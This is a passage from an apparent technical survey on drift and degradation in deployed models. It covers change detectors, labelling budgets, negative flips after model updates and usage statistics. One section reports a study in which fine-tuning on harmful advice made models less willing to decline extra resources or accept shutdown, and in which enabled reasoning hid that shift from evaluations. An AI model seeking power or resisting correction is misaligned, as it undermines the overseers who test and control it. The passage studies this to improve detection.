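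Summed over all outputs, the window's staleness is about 46 for both the slow decline and the step, which is the total change (0.2) multiplied by the average age of the cases in the window (232). But the slow decline never makes the window stale by more than about 2.3 points, while the step makes it stale by more than five points for about 350 outputs. A team that can tolerate a five-point error would have no problem with the slow decline but a serious one with the step.

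A team that knows the date of a step can discard everything from before it. By the rough formulas above, this gives a better estimate than the window after only about 18 new outputs. An estimate from so few outputs is very noisy, but the window would still consist almost entirely of outputs from before the change. For retraining, Webb and colleagues also consider the size of the change. They would probably refine the old model after a small abrupt change, while after a large one it might be best to start afresh.

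Teams usually know neither D nor the date of the step. Mazzetto and Upfal handle this with a method that starts from the most recent case and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the latest r cases with the latest 2r. If the two sets differ by no more than chance could explain, it doubles the window again. Otherwise it stops at r. Their guarantee covers steps as well as slow drift because it compares the result with the best window for the actual sequence of data, which may begin just after a step. The guaranteed error can be up to 21 times the best achievable bound, so the guarantee is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for estimating its size in any given week.

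The method can also keep data that a rule based on the drift rate would discard. In an example from the paper, the right answers in two small regions flip back and forth at every step. The changes add up to a large total drift, but every past distribution is close to the current one, so all of the old data remain useful. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) develops an adaptive method that estimates the frequencies of categories, such as types of request, and uses the data to estimate the sampling error.

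### How detectors work

Averaging over a window doesn't tell anyone that something has changed. Change detectors do this by raising an alarm when recent results are too bad to be a coincidence. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954. To look for a fall from 88% to 77.5% acceptable, it works as follows:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. Add ln(0.225/0.12) = 0.63 for every unacceptable output, and subtract 0.13 for every acceptable one (because ln(0.775/0.88) = −0.13).
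3. If the score drops below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

While 88% of outputs are acceptable, the score falls by an average of 0.036 per output and stays near zero. When only 77.5% are acceptable, it rises by an average of 0.043 per output. A threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 keeps false alarms to no more than one per 10,000 labelled outputs on average, and the score takes about 9.21/0.043 = 214 labelled outputs to reach it. A team that grades 20 outputs a day would wait about 11 days. This threshold is cautious, and a team that sets it by simulation could detect the fall sooner. But reducing false alarms always increases the delay. In this example, making them ten times rarer adds about 54 outputs.

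The CUSUM score rises on average only when more than 16.8% of outputs are unacceptable, roughly midway between the old rate and the rate the detector is tuned to detect. If the acceptable share falls to 84% and stays there, the score still declines on average, so an alarm depends on a chance run of unacceptable outputs. If the fall from 88% to 77.5% is spread over 2,000 outputs, the score starts to rise on average only after about 920 of them. The detector would usually have caught a one-step fall of the same size about 700 outputs before that point. Tuning CUSUM to a smaller fall makes it respond earlier to slow declines but later to large, sudden ones.

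The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, has a similar weakness. It compares each result with the running average of all results so far, so a slow decline in quality gradually becomes part of the baseline. If the share of unacceptable results rises steadily from 12% to 22.5%, the running average over that period is only about 17%.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, also uses the error rate since its last reset. After each output, it computes the error rate p and its standard error s, and it records their values, p_min and s_min, from the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and raises the alarm when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. If the share of correct outputs drops from 88% to 77.5% in one step after 1,000 outputs, DDM needs about 250 more on average to raise the alarm. If the drop comes after 10,000 outputs, it needs about 660, because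 the new errors are averaged with more of the earlier, better results.

ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing) avoids some of this by dropping old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would likely produce, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the average is stable and shrinks after a jump. With a threshold of three standard errors, ADWIN would detect a one-step fall of 20 points after about 50 outputs. If the same fall is spread over 2,000 outputs, detection takes roughly 1,200 outputs because adjacent stretches of data look nearly alike. By then the share has fallen by about 12 points. ADWIN's actual threshold is stricter than three standard errors, which makes both delays longer.

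### Comparing detectors on simulated changes

To measure these trade-offs, researchers need to know when a change happened, so they usually create it themselves. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors on 16 synthetic and real streams. The detectors mostly did worst on streams with gradual drift and best on those with abrupt shifts.

They also show how much a detector's record depends on the classifier whose errors it monitors. On one gradual stream, they tried Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive:

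| Classifier | Detector | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay, in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

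With Naive Bayes, ADWIN misses fewer changes and responds faster than the other two, but raises false alarms far more often. DDM looks very reliable with one classifier and almost unusable with the other. Teams should therefore be wary of choosing a detector from a published ranking without testing it on their own model's errors.

Scoring could partly explain the difference in detector performance between gradual and abrupt streams. In their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues credit an alarm only if it comes within a fixed number of cases after the change begins, when a slow change may have had little effect. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, are more generous and accept any alarm during the transition or within a set delay after its end. Most detectors still did worse on gradual changes, so scoring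 probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Their experiment used seven real datasets. They shuffled each one to remove existing drift and then introduced a change at a random point, for example by giving one class of cases a different label. In the gradual version, the probability that a case came from the new distribution rose steadily from zero to one. They tested 14 detectors, running 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. SEED and STEPD, two methods that compare recent results with older ones, did best overall, though their scores also dropped noticeably when the change was gradual.

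The order of the other detectors often depended on the speed of the change. When labels switched abruptly, HDDM-A, a detector based on Hoeffding's inequality, had an average rank of 5.4 out of 14. When they switched gradually, its average rank worsened to 10.5, while that of GMA, which uses a moving average, improved from 7.3 to 4.7. These ranks compare detectors with one another, so GMA did not necessarily perform better on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. A detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first when the features abruptly changed places but averaged 13.1 when the labels switched, which agrees with the theory.

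*What Changed?* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by first adjusting every detector until it raises no false alarms on streams without a change. After this adjustment, an input-only detector still missed every concept change. The study's own monitor had no false alarms and no misses, but this result comes from a few standard synthetic streams with ten random seeds.

All of these tests are easier than real use. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume a true label arrives immediately after every prediction, and that shuffling the data removes seasonal and other patterns in time. They also leave out incremental drift, such as that caused by a sensor wearing out, so their results for gradual change apply only to cases where old and new data are mixed.

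### When to pay for labels

If people have to label the outputs, a team must decide which labels are worth paying for. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) compares three policies. Under the first, the team buys a batch of labels at regular intervals. Under the second, it buys labels only when a monitor detects a change in the inputs or in the model's confidence. Under the third, the paper's own MLDEMON policy, it buys more labels when the monitor's signal is unusual but always buys some.

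A short calculation shows how many labels slow drift requires. To estimate the acceptable share to within ε, a team needs about 1/ε² labels. If the share moves by at most D per output, that estimate remains good for about ε/D outputs. The team must therefore label about

(1/ε²) / (ε/D) = D/ε³

of its outputs. With D = 0.0001 and an error of 10 points, that is one output in ten. With an error of 5 points, it is eight in ten. Halving the error costs eight times as many labels. Ginart and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, both regular labelling and MLDEMON achieve this rate in the worst case and no policy can beat it.

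Labelling data only after an alarm has no useful worst-case guarantee, however slow the drift, because the alarm may never come. In tests on eight data streams, some of them artificial, this policy often did better than regular labelling but sometimes did considerably worse. MLDEMON had the best overall trade-off between labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. With few labels, its average error in estimating accuracy was about 20% lower than the alarm-only policy's. The alarm-only policy did slightly better on one measure when the stream simulated increasing mask use during a pandemic, which favours this policy because masks are easy to see in the inputs.

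The theory behind MLDEMON assumes a limit on how much the distribution can change per step, which Ginart and colleagues defend by arguing that many real changes take days or weeks. An abrupt shift breaks that assumption. For a one-step fall of 20 points, D is 0.2, and the formula gives 200 labels per output for an error of 10 points. No labelling schedule can prevent a team from being badly wrong just after an unannounced jump. If the team knows the date of a release or a new requirement, however, it can save part of its labelling budget for that day. Labelling 185 randomly chosen outputs, as in the previous section, would let it estimate accuracy to within 10 points.

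### Staged rollouts, seasons and small releases

Some common situations don't fit neatly into either category. For example, a company might give a new model to 10% of its users on Monday and to everyone by Friday. Each user experiences a single step. In the company's overall figures, old and new outputs mix in changing proportions, which Gama and colleagues would call gradual drift and Webb and colleagues *probabilistic* drift:

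P_t = (1 − f_t) · P_old + f_t · P_new

where f_t is the share of requests that go to the new model.

The company should treat this as a step and analyse the two models separately. Suppose the old model gives 88% acceptable answers and the new one 77.5%. On Monday, the overall share falls by only about one point, and the company would need to grade about 3,800 outputs before that fall was twice the standard error. If it grades only the new model's outputs, it needs about 40. A customer who can't tell which model answered a request can't separate the outputs this way.

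When requests change with the seasons, older data can be more useful than recent data. If an assistant gets many homework questions every September, last September's requests may be a better guide than August's, but a sliding window will have dropped them. Webb and colleagues treat this as cyclical drift and note that its timing can be predictable. The transition may be abrupt, on the first day of school, or spread over several weeks. In both cases, the system can keep the old data, labeled by season, and use them again when that season returns. The old test results can also be reused, with the reweighting described in the previous section, provided that users still want the same kind of answer.

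Very short changes are a related problem. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, when online shops offer big discounts for a day. A system that adapts to that day's sales will be wrong on Tuesday unless it can restore the old model, so retraining would be a mistake even though the detector correctly detected the change.

A provider might release a slightly changed model every week, with each release lowering the acceptable share by half a point. Webb and colleagues concede that repeated abrupt drift is hard to separate from other extended drift unless stable periods lie in between. In practice, whether a team should treat these releases as abrupt shifts or gradual drift depends on how many labels it collects between them. With 100 labels a week, a 464-output window spans about five releases, so its estimate is out of date by at most about 2.5 points. This is smaller than the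 estimate's sampling error, so the team can treat the change as gradual. With 20,000 labels a week, the team could measure each half-point step separately, since about 17,000 labels are enough to make the step twice the standard error.

The smaller team risks approving every release because it compares each one only with the one before and finds no clear difference. After 21 weeks, the share would have fallen by 10.5 points, as much as it did when the mix of requests changed in the assistant example. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) recommends measuring drift between periods of different lengths, because a change that is invisible at one scale may be obvious at another. To do this, the team would need to compare quarters as well as weeks, and compare each new release with both its predecessor and a fixed reference version.

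## Controlled experiments on new data and replaced models

A team that compares each release with a fixed reference version on the same test requests is running a small controlled experiment, because only the model differs. Researchers also keep the model fixed and test it on newer data or data from somewhere else. In the formula for A_t, the first design varies the served model π, and the second varies the requests p and sometimes the right answers u. Either design can link a fall in quality to its cause, which is difficult in a live service where several things change at once.

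### One model, new data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts between places, times or groups of people. In one, a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In another, a model that identified land use from satellite images classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas correctly, but only 32.8% of those from Africa. On all ten datasets, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted data, and existing methods for handling shifts did not remove the gap.

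This consistency is partly by design, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if its shift substantially lowered performance. Their appendix lists shifts that did no appreciable harm, such as changes of location in driving scenes and of product category or year in Amazon reviews. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing remedies, but not for estimating how often shifts do harm.

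*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to changes over time, training models on older data and testing them on newer data in five datasets: school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. Performance dropped by 20% on average. None of the 13 methods tested eliminated the drop, including those designed to learn continually or to ignore differences between periods.

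They also selected datasets with large drops, so 20% is not an estimate for a typical system. The time spans are also long. The yearbook model is trained on portraits taken before 1970 and classifies portraits from as late as 2013, a gap far longer than the usual life of a hosted language model.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a model's age, the time since its last training. They tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare operations, transportation, finance and weather, and identified several patterns of decline. Age is the quantity that matters for a retraining schedule, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model got worse.

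### Time-ordered tests

Researchers often shuffle even time-ordered data before dividing them into training and test sets. The model then trains on cases from the same weeks as the test cases, so the test assumes stationarity. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications). They judged that 53 might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-ordered test.

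Researchers built a new benchmark from eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. To measure the effect of shuffling, they compared four methods on three time-ordered splits and three shuffled splits of the same size, repeating each run with 15 random starting points. The ranking of the methods differed between the two kinds of split. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test cases came from a later period. A team that chose its model using a shuffled test could therefore pick the wrong one for future use.

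Performance did not always get worse with time. On the loan-default data, the error rate fell as the data moved further from the training period. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that the later cases may have been easier to predict, and that a model trained on recent data would have done better still. A team that monitored only the error rate would have seen no reason to retrain.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that the same benchmark's training procedure kept the most useful data out of training. It set aside the latest cases before the cutoff as a validation set, which engineers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Cai and Ye left the test set unchanged but drew the validation cases at random from the whole period before the cutoff. This improved the models considerably, especially those that predict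 by looking up similar past cases.

They traced the improvement to training on cases closer to the test period and to a validation set that was a less biased guide to performance in that period. However, random splitting gave unstable results, so they designed a time-ordered split with the same two advantages, which did about as well and was more stable. Their result doesn't justify shuffling the test set, whose cases have to come later because they represent the future. But holding back the newest training cases for validation makes a model out of date before its release.

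### Special methods and plain retraining

Rubachev and colleagues also tested two methods meant to make models robust to shifts. DeepCORAL trains a network to represent data from different periods in similar ways. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the network's last layer on the latest 20% of the training data. Neither reliably beat an ordinary network. On house prices, the ordinary network's error was 0.2508, compared with 0.2645 for DeepCORAL and 0.2494 for Deep Feature Reweighting. On the weather data, both methods did slightly worse than the ordinary network. Averaging the predictions of several networks, a much older technique, helped more consistently.

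Experiments on language models mostly test whether a developer can keep updating an old model or has to train a new one from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first month and then updated it with each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. They tested each model on data from before, during and after the last month it was trained on. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a similar grid of training and test periods to compare different types of neural network.

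Li and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns a higher probability to the text that follows. The table converts their results for models with 3 billion weights into percentages above or below the perplexity of a model trained on all the months. "Replay" means that half the data in each update came from earlier months.

| Training method | Training text, in billions of tokens | Earlier months | Latest training month | Later months |
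|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new data only | 440 | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with replay and a declining learning rate | 440 | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | 1,160 | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Updating a model with replay of older data roughly matched periodic retraining while using 2.6 times less computation. The updated model did better on the latest month partly because it is never more than a month old, while the retrained one can be two years out of date. Without replay, the model largely forgot older web data. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises an updated model for changing its outputs, gave the same results as updating with no protection against forgetting.

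None of the methods helped much in the later months. The figures in that column average over the whole remaining period, which is more than a decade for the earliest models, so they probably overstate the decline in the first year after a release. But the three methods differ by only about two percentage points in that column, which suggests that better training on past data is not a substitute for new data.

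The right amount of old data depended on the subject. Replaying old data made predictions worse on the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library that first appeared in 2016, and better on the documentation for NumPy, which is much older and changes more slowly. Choosing a window length involves the same trade-off.

Li and colleagues found that no updating method beat retraining on every test. On 22 general tasks, the model trained from scratch on all the data averaged 50.6, compared with 49.3 for the replay method in the table. Their time-dependent tests used only perplexity, because scoring answers as right or wrong was too noisy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts this year's web pages well may still give poor advice about them.

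### What an average hides when the model changes

When a team replaces a model, it can run the same test on both versions and compare their answers case by case. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The negative flip rate over n cases is

NFR = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[old model right on case i, new model wrong on case i]

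where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 85% | 5% | 90% |
| Old model wrong | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The two-point gain is 7% positive flips minus 5% negative flips. The same two accuracy scores could occur with any negative flip rate from 0% to 8%. If the two models made mistakes independently, the rate would be 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%, so 5% is not an extreme example.

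With 1,000 test cases, the new model would win on 70 and lose on 50. The difference of 20 is only about 1.8 standard errors, which would be rather weak evidence of an overall improvement, but the team would have a list of 50 specific cases that used to work. Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which would make the rate here 5/90, or 5.6%. It also tests whether signals available while a model is answering can predict which answers will flip and, as its title indicates, finds none that works universally.

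Flips matter especially when people have learned where a model is reliable. For example, a model might be right on all 50 cases of an easy type and 40 of 50 cases of a hard type. Its user accepts the easy answers and checks the hard ones, correcting every mistake, so all 100 final answers are right. An update then raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 94%, with 47 right answers of each type. If the user still checks only the hard cases, the three new mistakes on easy cases go uncorrected, and the accuracy of the final answers falls to 97%.

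*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect with human participants and found that a more accurate update could reduce a team's performance if it made mistakes where the old model had been reliable. The paper proposed penalizing such mistakes during training. The harm should shrink as people learn the new model's weaknesses, but frequent releases give them less time to do so.

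### Training against negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, developed a version of this idea for image classifiers. They used *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs, but gave more weight to the cases the old model had classified correctly, because imitating it equally everywhere would also preserve its mistakes. They found that using a group of models as the reference, instead of a single one, reduced negative flips further.

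Later methods try to reduce negative flips at different points. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method that tries to preserve the correct class's margin over other classes, since a small shift in the boundary between classes can otherwise overturn even a confident correct prediction. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other approaches that set a maximum negative flip rate during training, or that keep the old model's predictions and choose between them and the new model's for each case.

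*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer replaces the general language model underneath a task-specific one. Negative flips occurred even when the task-specific training stayed identical. Training a small additional set of weights, called a compatibility adapter, reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, though many remained even in that best case.

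Most of these remedies require control over the new model's training. A company that uses a hosted model could instead keep using the old version alongside the new one and choose between their answers, but only until the provider withdraws the old version. The company would also have to pay for running both and would need some way to tell which answer is right.

Flips can occur even when the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them after a system's retriever, the component that finds documents for it to use, is replaced. An upgraded retriever can rank documents better on average while worsening the results for some queries, and a team that tests only its language model would not notice.

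### Equal scores, different models

Negative flips can occur even between two models with the same training data, design and test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. An engineer can't use the score to choose among them, although they may behave quite differently once deployed.

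Suppose every cat in the training pictures for the automatic cat door sits on a carpet and every dog stands on grass. One model might learn to recognise the animals, while another might learn to recognise the carpet. If the test pictures come from the same collection, both score 100%. At the door, all the animals stand on the same doorstep, so the second model can't tell cats from dogs.

D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting points, then tested them on harder data, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a camera type missing from the training data. Models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests differed much more on these. Rubachev and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their tabular data, where results from different starting points generally varied more on later cases than on shuffled ones.

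For a release gate, one good training run is therefore weak evidence about the next one, even if the team doesn't change its procedure. Training several models and testing each under the conditions expected in use reveals part of the problem, but it doesn't cover conditions the team hasn't thought of.

### Measuring a change against no change

The randomness in language models' answers complicates these comparisons. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each question in a tenth of the test, and is consistently right or wrong on the rest. Two runs of the same model will then show negative flips on about 2.5% of the questions and positive flips on another 2.5%.

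Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first measures this noise. In his *null test*, every version of a model answers every question twice, and he compares the two samples as if they came from different models, so the true difference is zero. In 40 comparisons on his main set of questions, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and a typical one was about 3 points in either direction. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

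He then produced changes of known size through *fine-tuning*, which is additional training on a smaller dataset. He trained two models with publicly available weights, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The "dose" was the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so comparing these models with one trained only on correct answers isolates the effect of the harmful ones.

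This choice of baseline mattered because training on correct advice also had side effects. It lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points when it answered without reasoning. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original models, he would have attributed some of this drop to the bad advice.

All the test questions were non-medical. The main set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were requests for clearly harmful help. A separate language model graded the answers. When it regraded 600 of them, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and most of the noise came from the tested models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a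 better grader.

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers to the resource questions, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase |
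|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. Training had therefore changed the model at lower shares too, but a test in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed it. The reasoning setting is part of π in the earlier formula, so a passed test applies only to the setting tested.

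Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along a direction associated with seeking power. At a 75% dose, Qwen's activity had shifted 71% as far as it did at the full dose, which is consistent with its answers without reasoning. This measurement is sensitive but not very specific, because training on correct advice caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content.

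A little reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75% dose, acceptable answers fell by about 21 points when the model answered immediately and 5 when it could first write 256 tokens. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, acceptable answers still fell by about 15 points. The reasoning was usually as acceptable as the answers, so there was little sign that the model planned something bad and concealed it.

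He offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have affected mainly direct answers. Reasoning may also give the original safety training another chance to influence the answer. Finally, about 97% of the baseline answers were already acceptable with reasoning on, which leaves less room for differences. This alone can't account for a hidden fall of 30 points.

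The null test also helps interpret a result of "no change". For the 75% dose with reasoning on, the data rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same number of questions was enough to reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more, or 8 to 11 points for Llama. Halving these limits would require four times as many questions. The harmful-request test was even less sensitive and could miss changes of 11 to 23 points.

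These results come from one author's study of two small models, and other researchers have yet to establish whether reasoning hides changes as well in larger ones. Most doses had only one training run, including the 90% dose at which the change first appeared with reasoning on. Kaplan discarded replies in which the model ran out of space while reasoning and asked again, which may have hidden some of the shift. His questions also looked like test questions, although the more test-like ones did not produce smaller changes. He induced every change deliberately and did not test a provider's ordinary updates, which need to be studied through repeated tests of live services.

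### What the experimenter decides

Controlling what changes makes these experiments informative but also limits them. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, divides existing data by one chosen characteristic so that nothing else differs between training and testing. This makes the cause of a failure clear, but someone has to choose the characteristic, and a real service may face several changes together. Researchers also choose the speed of a shift. Yao and colleagues deliberately left out sudden shifts, so their results provide little evidence about the weeks after a release or a new rule.

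Few of the experiments let the requirement change. The research-paper data is a partial exception: "neural network attack" was at first a typical phrase in computer security and later became more common in machine learning, so the same title might belong in a different category a few years later. Li and colleagues also include answers that people on question-and-answer sites accepted at the time. In both cases, however, the change in what counts as right is mixed with changes in the inputs.

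A cleaner experiment would keep the requests and outputs the same and change only the marking rule. A team could do this with little effort by re-marking the assistant's stored answers from the time of release under a rule that requires sources.

Kaplan did something close to this when he regraded his stored answers and excluded replies that took no position. The large effects remained. But a 6-point fall in Qwen's acceptable answers after training on risky financial advice shrank to 4.5 points, and its confidence interval now included zero.

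## Usage records and user studies of changing requests and requirements

Records of real use can show how large shifts tend to be and how quickly they happen, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the size of the shift. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, publish regular summaries of the requests they receive. These summaries describe the distribution of requests fairly well but contain much less about requirements, because logs seldom record how users judged the answers.

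### A year of ChatGPT requests

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. The sample covered only consumer accounts and excluded minors, logged-out users and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. To protect privacy, nobody on the team read the messages. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into broader topics.

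| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 7% | 11% |

The distance used earlier for the invented assistant, half the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.19 here. Over a year, that averages about 0.0005 a day, half the rate assumed for the assistant. A change in the mix of topics can move the share of acceptable answers by at most this distance times the gap between the best-handled and worst-handled topics. With the assistant's gap of 35 points, the limit is just under 7 points a year.

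This is slow for a team that grades 20 outputs a day. Even if the acceptable share changed as fast as the mix of topics, the window formula from the section on drift would give a window of about 1,100 graded outputs, or eight weeks' worth. The figure of 0.19 is a minimum, because it misses changes within broad topics. If people stopped asking for help with emails and began asking for whole reports, both would still count as writing. ChatGPT also had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and the mix of topics across so many people is bound to change more smoothly than at a company with 50 customers, where a single customer can change the mix by automating a monthly report.

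A type of use can also grow while its share falls. Work-related messages rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later, but their share of the total fell from 47% to 27% because non-work messages grew faster. The trend seems to have continued since then. OpenAI (2026) reported that the balance between work and non-work messages "continued in line with past trends" in the first quarter of 2026.

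*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. It found that the prevalence of topics changed substantially over time, with more conversational, reflective and personal use alongside practical use.

All these figures depend on automatic classifiers, which are more reliable for some questions than for others. Chatterji and colleagues checked theirs against human judgments of WildChat conversations. A separate work with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and reports agreement as κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its classifier for a conversation's purpose (work, coursework or personal) reached 0.82 on 194 hand-labelled conversations. Its classifier for the user's intent reached only 0.55, and only about a third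 of the messages it labelled as merely expressing something were labelled correctly.

In OpenAI's data, Chatterji and colleagues found that messages expressing a view or feeling, without asking for anything, grew from just under 8% to 13.8% of the total in a year. OpenAI's classifier may recognise these messages better than the one in the four-country study, but they are hard to label, so this six-point change is less certain than the decline in writing. A classifier that makes the same mistakes all year can still get the direction of a trend right. However, expecting its mistakes to stay the same is another stationarity assumption, and it may fail as people change how they write to chatbots.

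### Weekends, term dates and tax deadlines

Anthropic publishes its usage records as the Economic Index, and the early editions each drew on a single week. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer chat product, Claude.ai, and a million from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, so work stayed at about 46%. The share of conversations devoted to the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

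On this three-way division, usage shifted by a distance of 0.07 in three months, somewhat faster than ChatGPT's yearly rate. Some of this shift may have reversed soon afterwards, because students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample, and two separate weeks of data are not enough to distinguish a trend from the effect of a school holiday.

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling, which showed how much requests vary within a week. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. By this measure, a test set drawn only from weekday traffic is about twice as unrepresentative of Saturday's requests as a November test set is of February's.

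Some swings are much sharper. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed near that level on the 15th and fell sharply on the 16th. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Because these swings are predictable, a team can sample across the whole week and save last April's tax questions for next April, as it can with September's homework questions.

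### Jumps after a release

The clearest jump in these records came in April 2025, when the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media spiked after the product gained new image-generation capabilities. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share then fell but stayed above its earlier level. A team would therefore have overestimated later demand for images by retraining on the peak weeks, and underestimated it by dismissing the spike as temporary.

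Published charts can make an abrupt shift in usage look like gradual drift. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, plot each topic's share as an average over the preceding 28 days. If a share jumped overnight from 3% to 10% and stayed there, the chart would show 4.75% a week later and would take four weeks to reach 10%. Distinguishing an abrupt shift from gradual drift therefore requires the daily figures.

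The evidence from a later release is weaker. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the multimedia share rose to 7.8% of messages after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, but it gives no figure from just before the release and says the share had been rising all year. The share was already just over 7% in mid-2025, so if OpenAI measured both figures the same way, either the share had fallen in between or the total increase was small.

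*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) looked for changes within individual users. It measures the range of a participant's topics by *Shannon diversity*:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of the person's conversations about topic k. Someone who discusses only one topic scores 0, and someone who divides their conversations equally among four scores 1.39. Participants' diversity rose steadily, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They also turned to ChatGPT more often for sensitive subjects such as health and mental health.

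A change in users' requests after a new model's release is hard to attribute to the model itself, because a release usually also brings publicity, new features and different usage limits. Diversity calculated from a few conversations also tends to be too low, so people who use a chatbot more will appear to have broader interests unless the calculation corrects for the number of conversations.

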